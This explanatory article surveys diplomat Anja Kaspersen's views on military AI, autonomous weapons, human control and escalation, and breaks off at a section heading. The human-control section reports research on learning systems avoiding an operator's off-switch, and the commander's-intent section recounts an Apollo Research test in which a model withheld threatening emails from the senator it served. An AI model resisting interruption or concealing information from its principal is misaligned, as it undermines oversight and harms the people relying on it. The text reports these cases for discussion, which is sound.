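# Anja Kaspersen's views on military AI and lethal autonomous weapons

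## Who Anja Kaspersen is and where these views are recorded

Anja Kaspersen is a Norwegian diplomat who has worked on technology and security at the World Economic Forum, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the United Nations, and later as a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs (not the Carnegie Endowment). Since at least 2016 she has written and spoken about the military use of artificial intelligence: who controls the use of force, whether fear of one another will push rival states to move faster, what follows when the technology comes from commercial firms, and how much treaties can do about these issues. Her views are recorded in one long article, some essays, a short interview and several podcasts. She was usually the host of the podcasts, so readers need to distinguish her views from her guests'.

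### Career

Kaspersen led the work on geopolitics and international security at the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the Davos meetings. Her title is "Former Head" of that field in the byline of her 2016 article, but "Senior Director" in the Forum's profile, *Anja Kaspersen*, which also lists her as a member of the Executive Leadership Committee. She then became head of strategic engagement and new technologies at the ICRC, the humanitarian organisation most closely tied to the laws of war. The institutions' pages give no dates for that job, but it came before her UN post, which began in 2017 according to the Applied ML Days conference biography, *Anja Kaspersen*.

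At the UN, Kaspersen directed the Geneva branch of the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and was Deputy Secretary-General of the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating forum in the same city. Izumi Nakamitsu led UNODA as a whole, as the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, though some later biographies shorten Kaspersen's UNODA title so that she appears to have run the entire office. The distinction matters for the speeches discussed below. Kaspersen was still in the post in September 2019, when UNODA (2019) listed a statement she delivered to a meeting on cluster munitions. By 2021, a speaker biography for the SNF Nostos conference described her as a former director and a Carnegie Council senior fellow.

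She and Wendell Wallach, a scholar of technology ethics, founded and led the Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative at the Carnegie Council. The Council's *Anja Kaspersen* page now describes her as a former fellow. She is currently a director for frontier and critical technologies at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards. Her IEEE post overlapped with her fellowship. The Forum's profile, which is undated but mentions an award from 2024, also lists a seat on INTERPOL's ethics committee and a position at New York University.

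Kaspersen's doubts about treaties and her interest in standards predate her UN post in Geneva and her work at a standards body, though those jobs may have strengthened both. In *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race*, published in June 2016 before the UN post began, she already wrote that treaties were losing relevance. She was also already interested in soft governance, meaning standards, testing, certification, insurance and industry codes as opposed to binding law. She took that idea from Wallach and the legal scholar Gary Marchant, so the intellectual partnership also predates the Carnegie initiative.

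### What an autonomous weapon is

In the simplest case, the pilot of a small drone with an explosive charge watches a video feed, picks a target and steers the drone into it. Software may steady the flight, but a person chooses what to hit.

Software could also scan the drone's video, mark an object it classifies as a tank, and wait. Software that sorts information or proposes targets to a person who decides is called a decision-support system. If the drone cannot attack until that person approves, there is a "human in the loop". How much the approval is worth depends on what the person can see and how long they have to think, which the next section discusses.

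In the last case, someone launches the drone towards an area, and the software finds, selects and attacks a target with no further human action. That makes the drone a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). In 2016 the ICRC similarly described such a weapon as one that chooses its own targets and fires at them without human intervention.

Armies have now used such drones. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that were entirely beyond their operators' control. Their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously.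 Time for new rules* (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said AI had identified the targets.

Even in these cases, somebody chose fuel canisters as a class of target, and somebody chose the field near Bakhmut. They left the choice of the particular object and the moment to the machine. This is one reason states have never agreed on a definition. Kaspersen complained in 2016 that the debate was "mired in confusion". She said people mixed up platforms, such as drones, with the weapons they carry, and failed to separate a narrow task, such as destroying armoured vehicles in a set area, from an open-ended mission such as "win the war". She added that, depending on how one defined autonomy, such weapons might already be in service, and the clearest candidate was Israel's Harpy, a drone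 that homes in on radar signals.

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines what a ban would cover. A definition limited to machines that interpret open-ended missions would exclude every weapon that armies now own, while one that included every weapon that finds its own target after launch would cover equipment that has been in service for years. Government experts who met in Geneva in 2018 did not settle on a definition. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes autonomy as a spectrum and notes that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. Some delegations thought a working definition was essential, while others thought the talks could continue without one.

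There is more agreement on existing law. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. It applies equally to all three drones. Moffett thinks treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime, even though the drone was not searching for the people who died. The experts of 2018 affirmed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons but disagreed over whether it is enough.

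### The CCW and its consensus rule

The main forum for that disagreement is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the treaty's members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. A formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over the work.

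The members decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. A single country can block a proposal to start negotiating a treaty, the step that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged the members to take in November 2018. When the members renewed the Group's mandate in November 2017, they gave it ten days of meetings in 2018 and told it to adopt its report by consensus too. The report then went to the members' annual meeting, where one objection could again stop a proposal.

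At the 2018 session, for example, some delegations wanted a binding treaty. Others preferred a political declaration or more discussion of how to apply existing law, and one view was that no further legal measures were needed. The Group's report records these positions without endorsing any. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* describes how the 88 states at the August meeting approved the text at 1.15 in the morning, on an unofficial sixth day, with a single recommendation to keep exploring options. The states reached consensus on ten possible guiding principles, including that human responsibility must remain because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but not on what to do with them.

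Eight years later, the talks were still going. In March, Al-Monitor (2026) carried a Reuters report that 128 states were discussing a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, faced the same choice of whether to begin work on binding rules.

### The record from 2016 to 2026

The June 2016 article is the fullest single statement of Kaspersen's views, and the Forum printed it with a note that the views were the author's alone. However, she attributes some of its arguments to other people. She introduces the case for keeping a human in the loop with "Some argue" and the case for the weapons themselves with "Others even make a moral case". She asserts as her own view that there is a need for a new global platform to monitor emerging technologies. She borrows the argument for soft governance but mildly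 endorses it, commenting that it "holds promise".

The record of Kaspersen's UN years contains many appearances but very few of her own opinions. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2018)* (2018) lists five statements that she delivered that year, all of them Nakamitsu's remarks. Three were at CCW meetings, in April, August and November. The UN's report of the expert sessions confirms that Kaspersen spoke on Nakamitsu's behalf on 9 April and 27 August, as does an independent list kept by a disarmament group, Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). According to UNODA's list, she also spoke on Nakamitsu's behalf in Brussels in December 2018. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The Seventh European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Conference* (2019) names her among the speakers there and, read alone, would suggest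 that she was speaking for herself.

Speeches of this kind are evidence of the UN's position. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General's message to Meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), António Guterres called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and said that international law should prohibit them. A serving UN director would be unlikely to contradict this in public, so the speeches don't show whether Kaspersen agreed.

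*Why disarmament sits at the intersection between technology and security* (2018) is a short interview with Kaspersen that the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published from its AI for Good summit. Kaspersen called it worrying that AI could be used in new weapons, but she also saw uses for it in disarmament, where it could analyse large amounts of data to verify that states comply and to detect and trace weapons. She was pleased that people had become more willing to discuss risks. The written version does not address whether states should ban autonomous weapons.

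The Carnegie years are much better documented. Between them, the Council's current page and an older version of the Carnegie Council's *Anja Kaspersen* page list featured work from September 2022 to July 2024. Most of it concerns AI and society in general. Of the seven podcasts listed for 2024, only two have war or the military in the title. The items that bear most directly on weapons, or on the international rules that might govern them, are these:

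| Date | Title | Form | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2023 | *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism* | Podcast | Kaspersen and Wallach as hosts; Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as guest |
| 5 July 2023 | *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* | Proposal | The Council, with the IEEE |
| 7 July 2023 | *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* | Essay | Wallach and Kaspersen jointly |
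| 29 September 2023 | *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* | Submission to the UN | The AI & Equality Initiative |
| 4 October 2023 | *"Middleware" and Modalities for the International Governance of AI* | Essay | Kaspersen |
| 27 June 2024 | *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning* | Podcast | Kaspersen as host; Heather Roff, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, as guest |
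| 24 July 2024 | *AI & Warfare: A New Era for Arms Control & Deterrence* | Podcast | Kaspersen as host; Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security as guest |

Gill had chaired the Group of Governmental Experts in 2018, so he and Kaspersen had sat through the same sessions before their February 2023 conversation. The jointly written essay is good evidence that Kaspersen held its views in July 2023, but it does not show which author thought of them or how much either conceded to agree on the text. The institutional papers are weaker evidence, because an organisation's proposal may include points that an individual member would have left out.

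The record of Kaspersen's views is sparse after July 2024. No talk or article by her on military AI from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, though some may well exist. Her opinion of the Zaporizhzhia strike, or of the choice before the Review Conference, is therefore unclear, and her older statements are not a reliable guide to it.

### Whose claim is it?

The podcasts need the most care. Statements Kaspersen makes in her own voice count as her claims, even when they introduce a question, but the questions themselves do not, even leading ones. When she summarizes a guest's book, the views are the guest's unless she says she agrees. Her agreement then covers only the point she agreed with, not the reasoning behind it.

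In the Carnegie Council transcript of her conversation with Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst who has written two books on AI and war, Kaspersen begins by recalling that both of them belonged to an "early movement" that warned of AI's "inherent destabilizing and escalatory characteristics". She states this as her own view, unprompted and without hedging.

Later she brings up commander's intent, the purpose behind an order, which lets subordinates adapt when circumstances change. She tells Scharre that conveying it is hard work and that the new systems only correlate information, "without reasoning or contextual awareness". Then she asks whether armed forces risk relying on something that will become a problem. Scharre replies, "The answer is absolutely yes". The description of the technology is Kaspersen's own. Her question clearly invited Scharre's "yes", but interviewers also invite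 opinions they don't share.

In other exchanges, it is harder to tell whether Kaspersen is stating her own view. After Scharre explains how badly the US military buys commercial technology, she remarks, "So procurement has become a strategic issue." This could be her own conclusion or a host's way of moving the conversation along, so on its own it is weak evidence of her views. She also tells Scharre that she appreciates how *Four Battlegrounds*, the newer of the two books, avoids the phrase "arms race", which shows some sympathy with that choice of words. The argument that follows, that the US military spends only about 1 percent of its budget on AI and so cannot be in an arms race, is entirely Scharre's. In the same conversation, Scharre also complains that the CCW runs on consensus and struggles to get everyone to agree, although he adds that Kaspersen knows this well.

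The Council's summary of the episode doesn't separate the host's views from the guest's. It reads "they offer cautions" about applying ideas such as arms races and deterrence to AI. The transcript is a better guide, but readers still have to check who made each remark.

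## Human control over the use of force

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding, time and authority over a use of force to be responsible for it. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a disarmament group, coined the phrase, and such control has since become a common demand in the debate on autonomous weapons. Kaspersen is not known to have endorsed the requirement in writing. In her early writing she questions the arrangements that are supposed to provide such control, and in later remarks she discusses how reliance on software affects military judgment.

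### The doubts of 2016

In 2016 Kaspersen presented the case for meaningful human control as an argument made by others. She accepted that keeping a human in the loop would rule out fully autonomous systems, for which both the person and the law might be a hindrance. Most of the passage is about how the safeguards could fail.

Under "sliding autonomy", a weapon operates on its own and involves a person only in unusual circumstances, so its supervisor may not be paying attention. Tests of self-driving cars suggested that people who supervise a mostly automatic system struggle to stay alert and lose track of what is happening around them. An inattentive supervisor still has the authority to stop an attack, but may not understand the situation well enough to know when to do so.

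An off-switch may not work. Kaspersen cited a paper by DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how an operator could safely interrupt a learning system. A system rewarded for finishing its task can learn to avoid interruptions. The researchers proposed a way to prevent this but were unsure whether it would work for every algorithm. Kaspersen added that it is hard to predict when anyone would need to use the switch.

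An enemy could also use something like the Stuxnet worm to corrupt the weapon's objectives remotely, and the supervisor would then be overseeing a weapon that was following the enemy's instructions.

The point about attention has held up best, and Kaspersen made it again in 2024. The off-switch paper is less relevant to most weapons, because a drone whose software stops learning before launch cannot learn to resist its operator. The practical question for such a drone is whether a stop signal can reach it.

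Kaspersen set out the case that others make for letting machines decide. They argue that fewer soldiers would die or come home traumatised, and that if an algorithm were better than the best-trained soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, humanitarian considerations might even oblige commanders to take people out of the decision. She weighed this against the worry that politicians would go to war more readily if they were sending robots, and that the technology would sooner or later reach people with "scant regard for humanitarianism".

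Kaspersen was still wary of the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2024. In a Carnegie Council conversation with Heather Roff that June, she said social scientists could discuss the meaning of "meaningful", "human control" and "autonomy" for weeks. Roff, who had worked with Moyes from 2014 to give the idea some content, said it never required a human in the loop, contrary to the reading in Kaspersen's 2016 article. It required testing before a war, limits on use and targeting during it, and ways to hold individuals accountable afterwards, Roff said. She thought the US Defense Department's standard of "appropriate human judgment" was similar but narrower, since it mostly concerns whether engineers built the system correctly and whether the operator used it correctly in the moment.

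On Roff's reading, the inattentive supervisor is a smaller problem than Kaspersen made it in 2016. A weapon could be under meaningful control even if nobody was watching it, as long as people had tested it, limited where and for how long it could search for targets, and accepted responsibility for the results. But this reading makes it much harder to say when control is missing.

### Commander's intent

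Kaspersen's later argument is about command. Her remarks to Scharre about commander's intent, in the Carnegie Council transcript, can be set out in four steps:

1. Command depends on people interpreting the intent behind an order.
2. Battlefields are imperfect and change fast, so no order can cover every situation.
3. The new systems correlate information but do not reason or grasp context.
4. Armed forces that rely on them therefore risk weakening their own judgment and resilience.

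She asserted the first three, while the fourth is the most natural reading of her question. Scharre's emphatic yes only partly supports that reading, because he went on to talk mainly about cybersecurity and about systems that people can fool. Kaspersen had to prompt him at the end ("And the issue of intent?") before he discussed the danger of people no longer making the decisions they should make.

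Scharre's answer to that was less favourable to her. Suppose a commander orders soldiers to seize a hill, and they find the enemy on the next one. They understand that the commander wanted the hill with the enemy on it. Scharre agreed that older software, which follows fixed rules, cannot make that adjustment. But he thought large language models were "starting to get toward a place" where they could follow human intent in some ways. He could imagine giving an AI agent broad guidance and letting it work out the rest, though he said this remained to be seen.

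Kaspersen's wording of the third premise covered both general-purpose models and the software in cheap attack drones. By late 2026 the premise is clearly false of the strongest general-purpose models. They reason through hard problems and work for hours on loosely worded instructions, which they could not do without inferring much of what the user meant. The premise still fairly describes the drone software, which compares a camera image with the categories in its training data.

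A weaker form of the argument may still hold. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, whom Kaspersen interviewed in 2021, compared the use of military AI to mission command, the army practice of delegating decisions to whoever is closest to the action. In the Carnegie Council transcript, he says that a commander can use empathy to guess how a human subordinate will behave, and that this is far harder with a different form of cognition. He also points out that commanders change their minds as a battle unfolds, so somebody has to communicate the new intent to the machine, however intelligent it was at launch.

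Even a system that understands its user's intent may not act on it as the user would wish. Scharre described a test by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, in which a model screened a fictional senator's emails. Hackers threatened to publish the emails if the model told the senator about them. With the right prompting, the model kept quiet, reasoning that it was protecting the senator. It had some idea of what the senator would want but still withheld what the senator most needed to know. Kaspersen responded to this part of the discussion by saying that people might oversee such systems better by "understanding what they are not", advice that has held up better than her claim that the systems cannot reason.

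Better models do not settle who is responsible for an attack. Payne explained that in existing military practice, a commander must give lawful orders and a subordinate must refuse unlawful ones. He asked how this could work when the subordinate is a machine and the tactical commander has never studied its algorithm. He suspected that responsibility would move towards companies and governments. Kaspersen suggested that he meant "the decision about embedding such systems to begin with", and he agreed. She was clarifying his answer, so the exchange is weak evidence that she has her own theory of responsibility.

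Kaspersen made her clearest statement on this side of the argument when she read Scharre a passage from his first book, *Army of None*, in which he writes that machines cannot create meaning, or tell people what to value or which choices to make. She told him he was right that they cannot create meaning. A critic could reply that people can decide on the values in advance and have the machine apply them. That would keep people responsible only if they could foresee reasonably well what the machine would do with those values, so Payne's worry applies here too.

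### Lawful weapons and harmful ones

Kaspersen also told Scharre that some people expect AI weapons to comply closely with international humanitarian law (IHL) because they are so precise. She objected that "being compliant with IHL might not imply that they are not harmful". She did not give a full argument, but her surrounding remarks suggest that precision can cause problems of its own, which planners have to offset. She had just recalled Scharre's example of aircraft that wear out a carrier's deck by landing so precisely on the same spot. A little later she added that these technologies have secondary and tertiary effects as well as primary ones "once they are embedded into a certain context".

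IHL supports her point, because it permits attacks on combatants and does not forbid all civilian deaths. An army could obey it in every strike and still kill many people. If precise weapons are also cheap and quick to use, commanders may order more strikes, which would increase the total lawful harm.

Scharre's first response was that weapons are supposed to cause harm, and that the aim is to harm the right people in lawful circumstances. He thought a decade of debate had shown that armies can comply with IHL when using autonomous weapons, and that the real question was whether states will do so. That depends partly on the weapon, since landmines, for instance, go on killing civilians long after a war. It depends more on how much a government cares about avoiding civilian casualties, which he said varies considerably, and on whether its restraint lasts. Unrestricted submarine warfare caused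 much anxiety after the First World War, yet the United States adopted it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

This is a good answer to people who think autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful, but it does not fully answer Kaspersen, who asked about harm that remains when a state complies. The Pearl Harbor example supports her concern, because it suggests that a weapon's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to how a frightened government will use it.

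Earlier in the conversation, Scharre had explained more precisely what machines can take over. If a person is holding an object that could be a rifle or a rake, there is a factual answer about which it is, and with enough good images engineers could probably train a system to get it right more often than a human would. But whether anyone may attack that person depends on what the person has been doing and what is happening nearby, and reasonable people can disagree about it. A farmer may own a rifle, for example, and a fighter may be trying to surrender. Scharre expected that judgment to require humans "for some time".

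Even the factual half is less reliable in war than in a laboratory. Payne mentioned an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a turtle so that a computer classified it as a rifle with high confidence. An enemy has good reason to try the same thing. Kaspersen gave a similar warning in 2016 when she wrote about spoofing.

Playing devil's advocate, Roff asked what would happen if engineers one day had enough data to recognise fighting as a pattern of behaviour, with a known error rate. The technical objection to machines that target people would then fail, and defenders of human control would need a moral one. But somebody would still have to decide how many wrongly identified people are acceptable, and that decision cannot be derived from data.

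### Moral distance

Kaspersen often refers to Christopher Coker, a scholar of war who was her professor. She told Scharre that Coker used to say technology was not making war more humane but "just removing the inhumanity away from us". She noted that war looks different to those who wield the technology than to those on the receiving end.

She then asked whether AI might desensitise people to the ethics of what they do, in war and elsewhere, and turn them into "mere spectators". She said she had no answer, but added a few minutes later that people should not remove "that reciprocity because it makes us numb to what we are engaging with".

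Scharre replied that weapons have put physical and psychological distance between enemies since the bow and arrow. Distance can make attackers more careful, because they are not in danger and can take the time to avoid civilians, but it can also let them ignore whom they are bombing. He said there were examples of both. When Kaspersen asked Roff whether technology made war more or less humane, Roff answered that war is inhumane regardless and that the people being bombed feel the same blast, though those who fight from afar may see it differently.

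Neither conversation included evidence that AI numbs soldiers more than earlier long-range weapons did. Scharre's main example was people who are polite in person and nasty on Twitter. The case that AI creates a new kind of distance has to rest on a person's ability to hand over part of the decision as well as the physical act, rather than on physical distance.

Kaspersen treats that idea most fully in *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023), a Carnegie Council essay she wrote with Kobi Leins and Wendell Wallach. Its main subject is generative AI and its effects on democracy and work, not weapons. The essay starts from Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann as an ordinary man who did evil by following instructions without question. The three writers argue that AI encourages "subservience to a non-human and inhumane master" which can state falsehoods with great confidence.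 They add that AI developers are not comparable to Eichmann.

They also argue that handing information to an unreliable system gives people plausible deniability, just as a business can hire consultants to justify something it should not do. They borrow the term "moral outsourcing" from the technology ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, who used it for talk that shifts blame from people to an algorithm.

This would apply to an officer who approves a target because the software recommended it. The officer can say that the computer chose the target, and the programmers can say that the officer approved it. The essay does not discuss such a case, however, and its argument belongs to all three of its authors. It offers no measurements of how often people defer to machines. Its comparison with Eichmann is also imperfect, because he obeyed human superiors, whereas an officer is normally free to reject a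 software recommendation. Time pressure and habit may make that freedom hard to use, as with Kaspersen's tired supervisor.

### A pilot and a drone

Payne used the F-35 to argue that human control is less clear than it looks, even when a pilot pulls the trigger. The pilot decides what to attack based on what the aircraft's intelligence fusion system presents, and that system uses machine learning. "AI is already in the decision-making loop along with humans," he told Kaspersen. He wanted to show how hard it would be to write an arms control agreement that specifies which part of a system must stay human. Kaspersen did not comment on the example.

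One standard for judging human control, which Human Rights Watch (2020) drew from states' statements, is that an operator should understand both the surroundings and how the system works. The F-35 pilot is in the loop but sees the surroundings largely through the software, and may never consider an object that the software leaves out. Filtered information removes control when the pilot has no means or no time to check it. Filtering alone does not remove control, since pilots have always depended on maps, radar and other people's reports.

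Moffett thinks that using AI in decisions about strikes has been more controversial, and deadlier for civilians, than autonomous weapons. He points to the rapid production of targets in the US campaign against Iran and to the strike on a school in Minab, which officials blamed on outdated data.

In the Zaporizhzhia strike, by contrast, no human controlled the final attack. Kramer (2026) first reported the strike in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and once close, it picked its exact target on its own, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

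The evidence that no one was steering the drones is fairly strong, though most of it comes from one side in the war. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen or so in the group was transmitting radio signals. They contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Because the one in the fatal drone was unencrypted, Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed which objects it would attack. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

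Moffett describes the drones as beyond their operators' control, which is accurate for the last part of the flight. The drone had no antenna, so its operators could not approve the target, update the order or call it back when people ran across its path. None of the remedies that Kaspersen doubted in 2016 was ever available. But people had already chosen the petrol station and the kind of object to hit. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming such drones at civilian objects as well as military recruitment centres.

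A human pilot with the same orders might have seen the three people and turned away, or might have flown into the propane tanks anyway. The strike therefore gives some support to both sides of the conversation between Kaspersen and Scharre. It shows what a force loses when it gives up the ability to stop an attack, and that human control offers little protection when the humans choose a civilian target.

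The machines had more latitude in the attack near Bakhmut two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the ten Ukrainian drones were told to destroy everything they encountered. A list of propane tanks at least limits the software to identifying objects. In his example, Scharre wanted humans to decide whether a person may be attacked, and an order to destroy everything leaves that decision to software.

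In most AI drones, the software still locks on only after a remote pilot has selected the target. Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI, since an ordinary artillery shell cannot identify what it is about to hit. This is a version of the moral case from Kaspersen's 2016 article. Its strength depends on what the AI replaces, because a drone that can recognise a tank may be better than an ordinary shell but worse than an attentive pilot.

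### Control over a weapon's whole life

In both cases the important human decisions came before the attack, when engineers decided what the pilot would see and operators decided what the drone would look for. This is an argument for exercising control throughout a weapon's life. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) takes this approach to autonomous and intelligent systems in defence. It is meant to help people identify the technical considerations that legal requirements raise and determine human responsibility and accountability "across the entire lifecycle".

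The published description of the framework does not name Kaspersen, and her post at the IEEE is not a reason to credit her with it. Her link to the idea is slight. Four months before the framework came out, Roff described controls before and during a war, and Kaspersen remarked, "Which is also the life cycle aspect." She evidently knew the approach and seemed comfortable with it, but she did not develop it.

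Its weakness is that almost any weapon might pass. If choosing a target list counts as control, the builders of the Zaporizhzhia drone could claim to have exercised it. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* argues that an attacker may sometimes meet legal duties by relying on an autonomous weapon, while other circumstances call for a great deal of direct human involvement. One duty it lists is to cancel or suspend an attack when circumstances change. A drone without an antenna can do that only if its software detects the change, so the early decisions cannot make up for everything that happens later. Diplomats in Geneva have been working with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticizes their draft for dropping a requirement for predictable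 and explainable effects.

Early control also depends on testing. Kaspersen told Roff that governments, including their armed forces, have too few people trained to operate and maintain these systems, and called this "a serious, serious security threat". She also worried that countries measure performance differently and have not agreed on what the terms mean. In 2016 she had quoted the roboticist Alan Winfield on a more basic problem: a system that keeps learning may no longer be the one that engineers tested.

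Roff supplied most of the practical detail. She said that a robot trained in California may fail in a jungle because its sensors pick up things it has never encountered, and that a range of behaviour is harder to specify than, say, a radio frequency. She also said that the standards for responsible AI that organisations had adopted so far dealt with company procedures, not technical performance. Any lifecycle framework could have the same weakness, because an army could complete all the paperwork and still field a weapon that nobody understands.

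Kaspersen's remarks on ethics in the same conversation fit this concern with early decisions. She and Wallach had been promoting what they called a new theory of ethics, which she described as "a practical tool" that grapples with the tensions that arise when people build and use a technology. Roff, who disagreed on some points, compared this to Aristotle's practical wisdom. Kaspersen wanted buyers to ask what problem they have and whether it needs AI at all. She thought most procurement officers did not understand that the technique inside a product has to fit the problem, "which in most cases is probably a human problem".

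## Escalation, speed and dual-use technology

In 2016, Kaspersen argued that an arms race in AI was beginning and would probably be less stable than the Cold War. She also expected commercial technology to put autonomous weapons within reach of terrorists. By 2024 she still thought AI was escalatory, but she had become more careful about the term "arms race" and talked more about the companies that armed forces depend on.

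### The arms race of 2016

Kaspersen's evidence for an arms race was fairly thin. Russia had unveiled a humanoid military robot, the US and Chinese militaries were investing heavily, and the United States had a "third offset" strategy to stay technologically ahead of its rivals. She thought the strategy pointed to "an incipient AI arms race". Apart from rivalry between states, she said, governments might want to understand the technology themselves if nobody could stop a group like ISIS from building killer robots.

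The Cold War's stability is usually explained by mutually assured destruction, in which each superpower expected that if it attacked, the other would destroy it in return. This required each side to predict the other's response reasonably well. Kaspersen worried that nobody can easily predict what AI systems will do when they engage with each other. She took this from a TechEmergence survey of AI researchers, some of whom also feared that trading algorithms could interact unexpectedly and bring down the financial system.

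The article does not explain how two military systems would interact to start or widen a war, and the survey shows only that AI researchers were worried. The Cold War was also less predictable than the comparison suggests. In the 2021 Carnegie Council interview, Payne told Kaspersen about Curtis LeMay, the US Air Force chief who urged President Kennedy to invade Cuba in 1962. When Kennedy asked how the Soviet leader would respond, LeMay said he would do nothing. The Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons and, in Payne's view, would probably have used them.

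Payne also described a more specific way AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Britain keeps all its nuclear missiles on submarines, which are safe only while they are hard to find. AI is good at finding patterns in noisy data, so with better sensors it might one day find them. Payne did not know how close anyone was to this, because that information is secret. He was not worried about the United States, which also has nuclear weapons on land and in the air, but he thought North Korea's small arsenal might be vulnerable. A government that fears losing its only deterrent has a reason to use it early. This danger comes from AI working well, whereas Kaspersen's 2016 argument was about AI behaving unpredictably.

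### A drone, a camera, face recognition and a gun

The article's clearest example, also from the survey, is a weapon that combines a quadcopter drone, a high-resolution camera, a face-recognition algorithm and a gun. It flies over a crowd, photographs people's faces, compares them with pictures of the intended victim, and fires if one matches closely enough. Kaspersen thought the algorithm would not have to be much better than the best ones of 2016.

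A quadcopter, face recognition and a gun could be combined into an autonomous weapon, but only the gun is a weapon by itself. Companies were developing quadcopters to deliver packages, and shops could use face recognition to spot valued customers. A government could restrict guns, but it could hardly ban the other parts without banning useful products. Kaspersen therefore thought that any armed group could potentially turn AI into a weapon once people could buy the technology off the shelf.

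Making the parts work together is harder than buying them. If the algorithm wrongly matched one face in a thousand, it would pick out about five strangers in a crowd of 5,000. The drone would also have to aim while hovering and cope with the gun's recoil. Kaspersen expected armies to hold back a weapon that was "only 80 percent ready", while a group like ISIS might use it anyway.

She predicted that building an assassination drone would sooner or later become "trivially easy" for criminal gangs. She was right about the parts, since the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia ran on cheap commercial minicomputers. But Russia's armed forces sent those drones, and their software searched for propane tanks rather than particular people, so the attack does not show that criminal gangs can now easily build an assassination drone.

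### How uncertainty could lead to escalation

In her 2024 conversation with Scharre, Kaspersen called AI's destabilizing and escalatory characteristics "inherent". A few minutes later, she said more cautiously that the competition might not be a race towards "the classical escalatory behavior", although there was an element of that, and that AI "can lead to some of these escalatory patterns". This weaker claim is easier to defend, because much military AI is used only for tasks like managing recruitment or booking medical check-ups.

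She did not set out how the escalation would happen. Payne's interview supplies most of the steps:

1. States expect AI to make a large difference in war, but they are unsure how large, and who will be better at using it.
2. Each one invests because of what it fears its rival has or is acquiring.
3. The rival sees this investment and responds in kind. This is a security dilemma, a spiral in which one state's precautions look threatening to another.
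4. In a crisis, a state that believes its rival has handed decisions to machines expects the rival to escalate quickly, and feels pressure to act first.

Kaspersen came closest to stating the second step when she summarized *Army of None* in the Carnegie Council transcript, saying that responses to perceived capabilities may matter as much as real ones. That is weak evidence of her own view, although it fits her other remarks. When she raised the security dilemma with Payne, she likewise attributed it to him.

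She has also asked whether competition makes states more reckless, without giving her own answer. In Carnegie Council's *Can We Code Power Responsibly?* (2023), she asked Carl Miller, a researcher at the think tank Demos, whether the appetite to lead could make people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. "For states, yes," he replied, though he was mainly talking about regulation.

The evidence for the fourth step is a war game that RAND, an American research organisation, ran about a year before Payne's interview. He described it from memory. Players around a table acted out a fictional crisis in East Asia, with the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other. As far as he knew, no computers took part. The players were told to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems advising or deciding on strategy. The mix of human and machine differed between the sides,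 and neither was sure what the other's systems could do. Players tended to assume that the enemy's system was more autonomous and more willing to escalate than their own, so they moved first, and the crisis escalated rapidly.

The game cannot show how real AI systems would behave, because it included none. It is better evidence of what people believe when they think they face a machine, and the fourth step depends on those beliefs. But the instructions gave players those beliefs, and players with no real lives at stake may be bolder than a president. Payne did not know whether a real crisis would go the same way and said the question needed much more experimental research.

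Machines could also make some clashes less dangerous. Payne guessed that a robot disabling another robot is less provocative than one killing a crew. He recalled that China had once picked up an American underwater drone near its coast and returned it fairly quickly. Nobody knew what would happen if a country kept one. If governments think destroying robots has few consequences, they may do it more often, so fewer deaths in each incident would not necessarily mean less risk overall.

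### Whether there is an arms race

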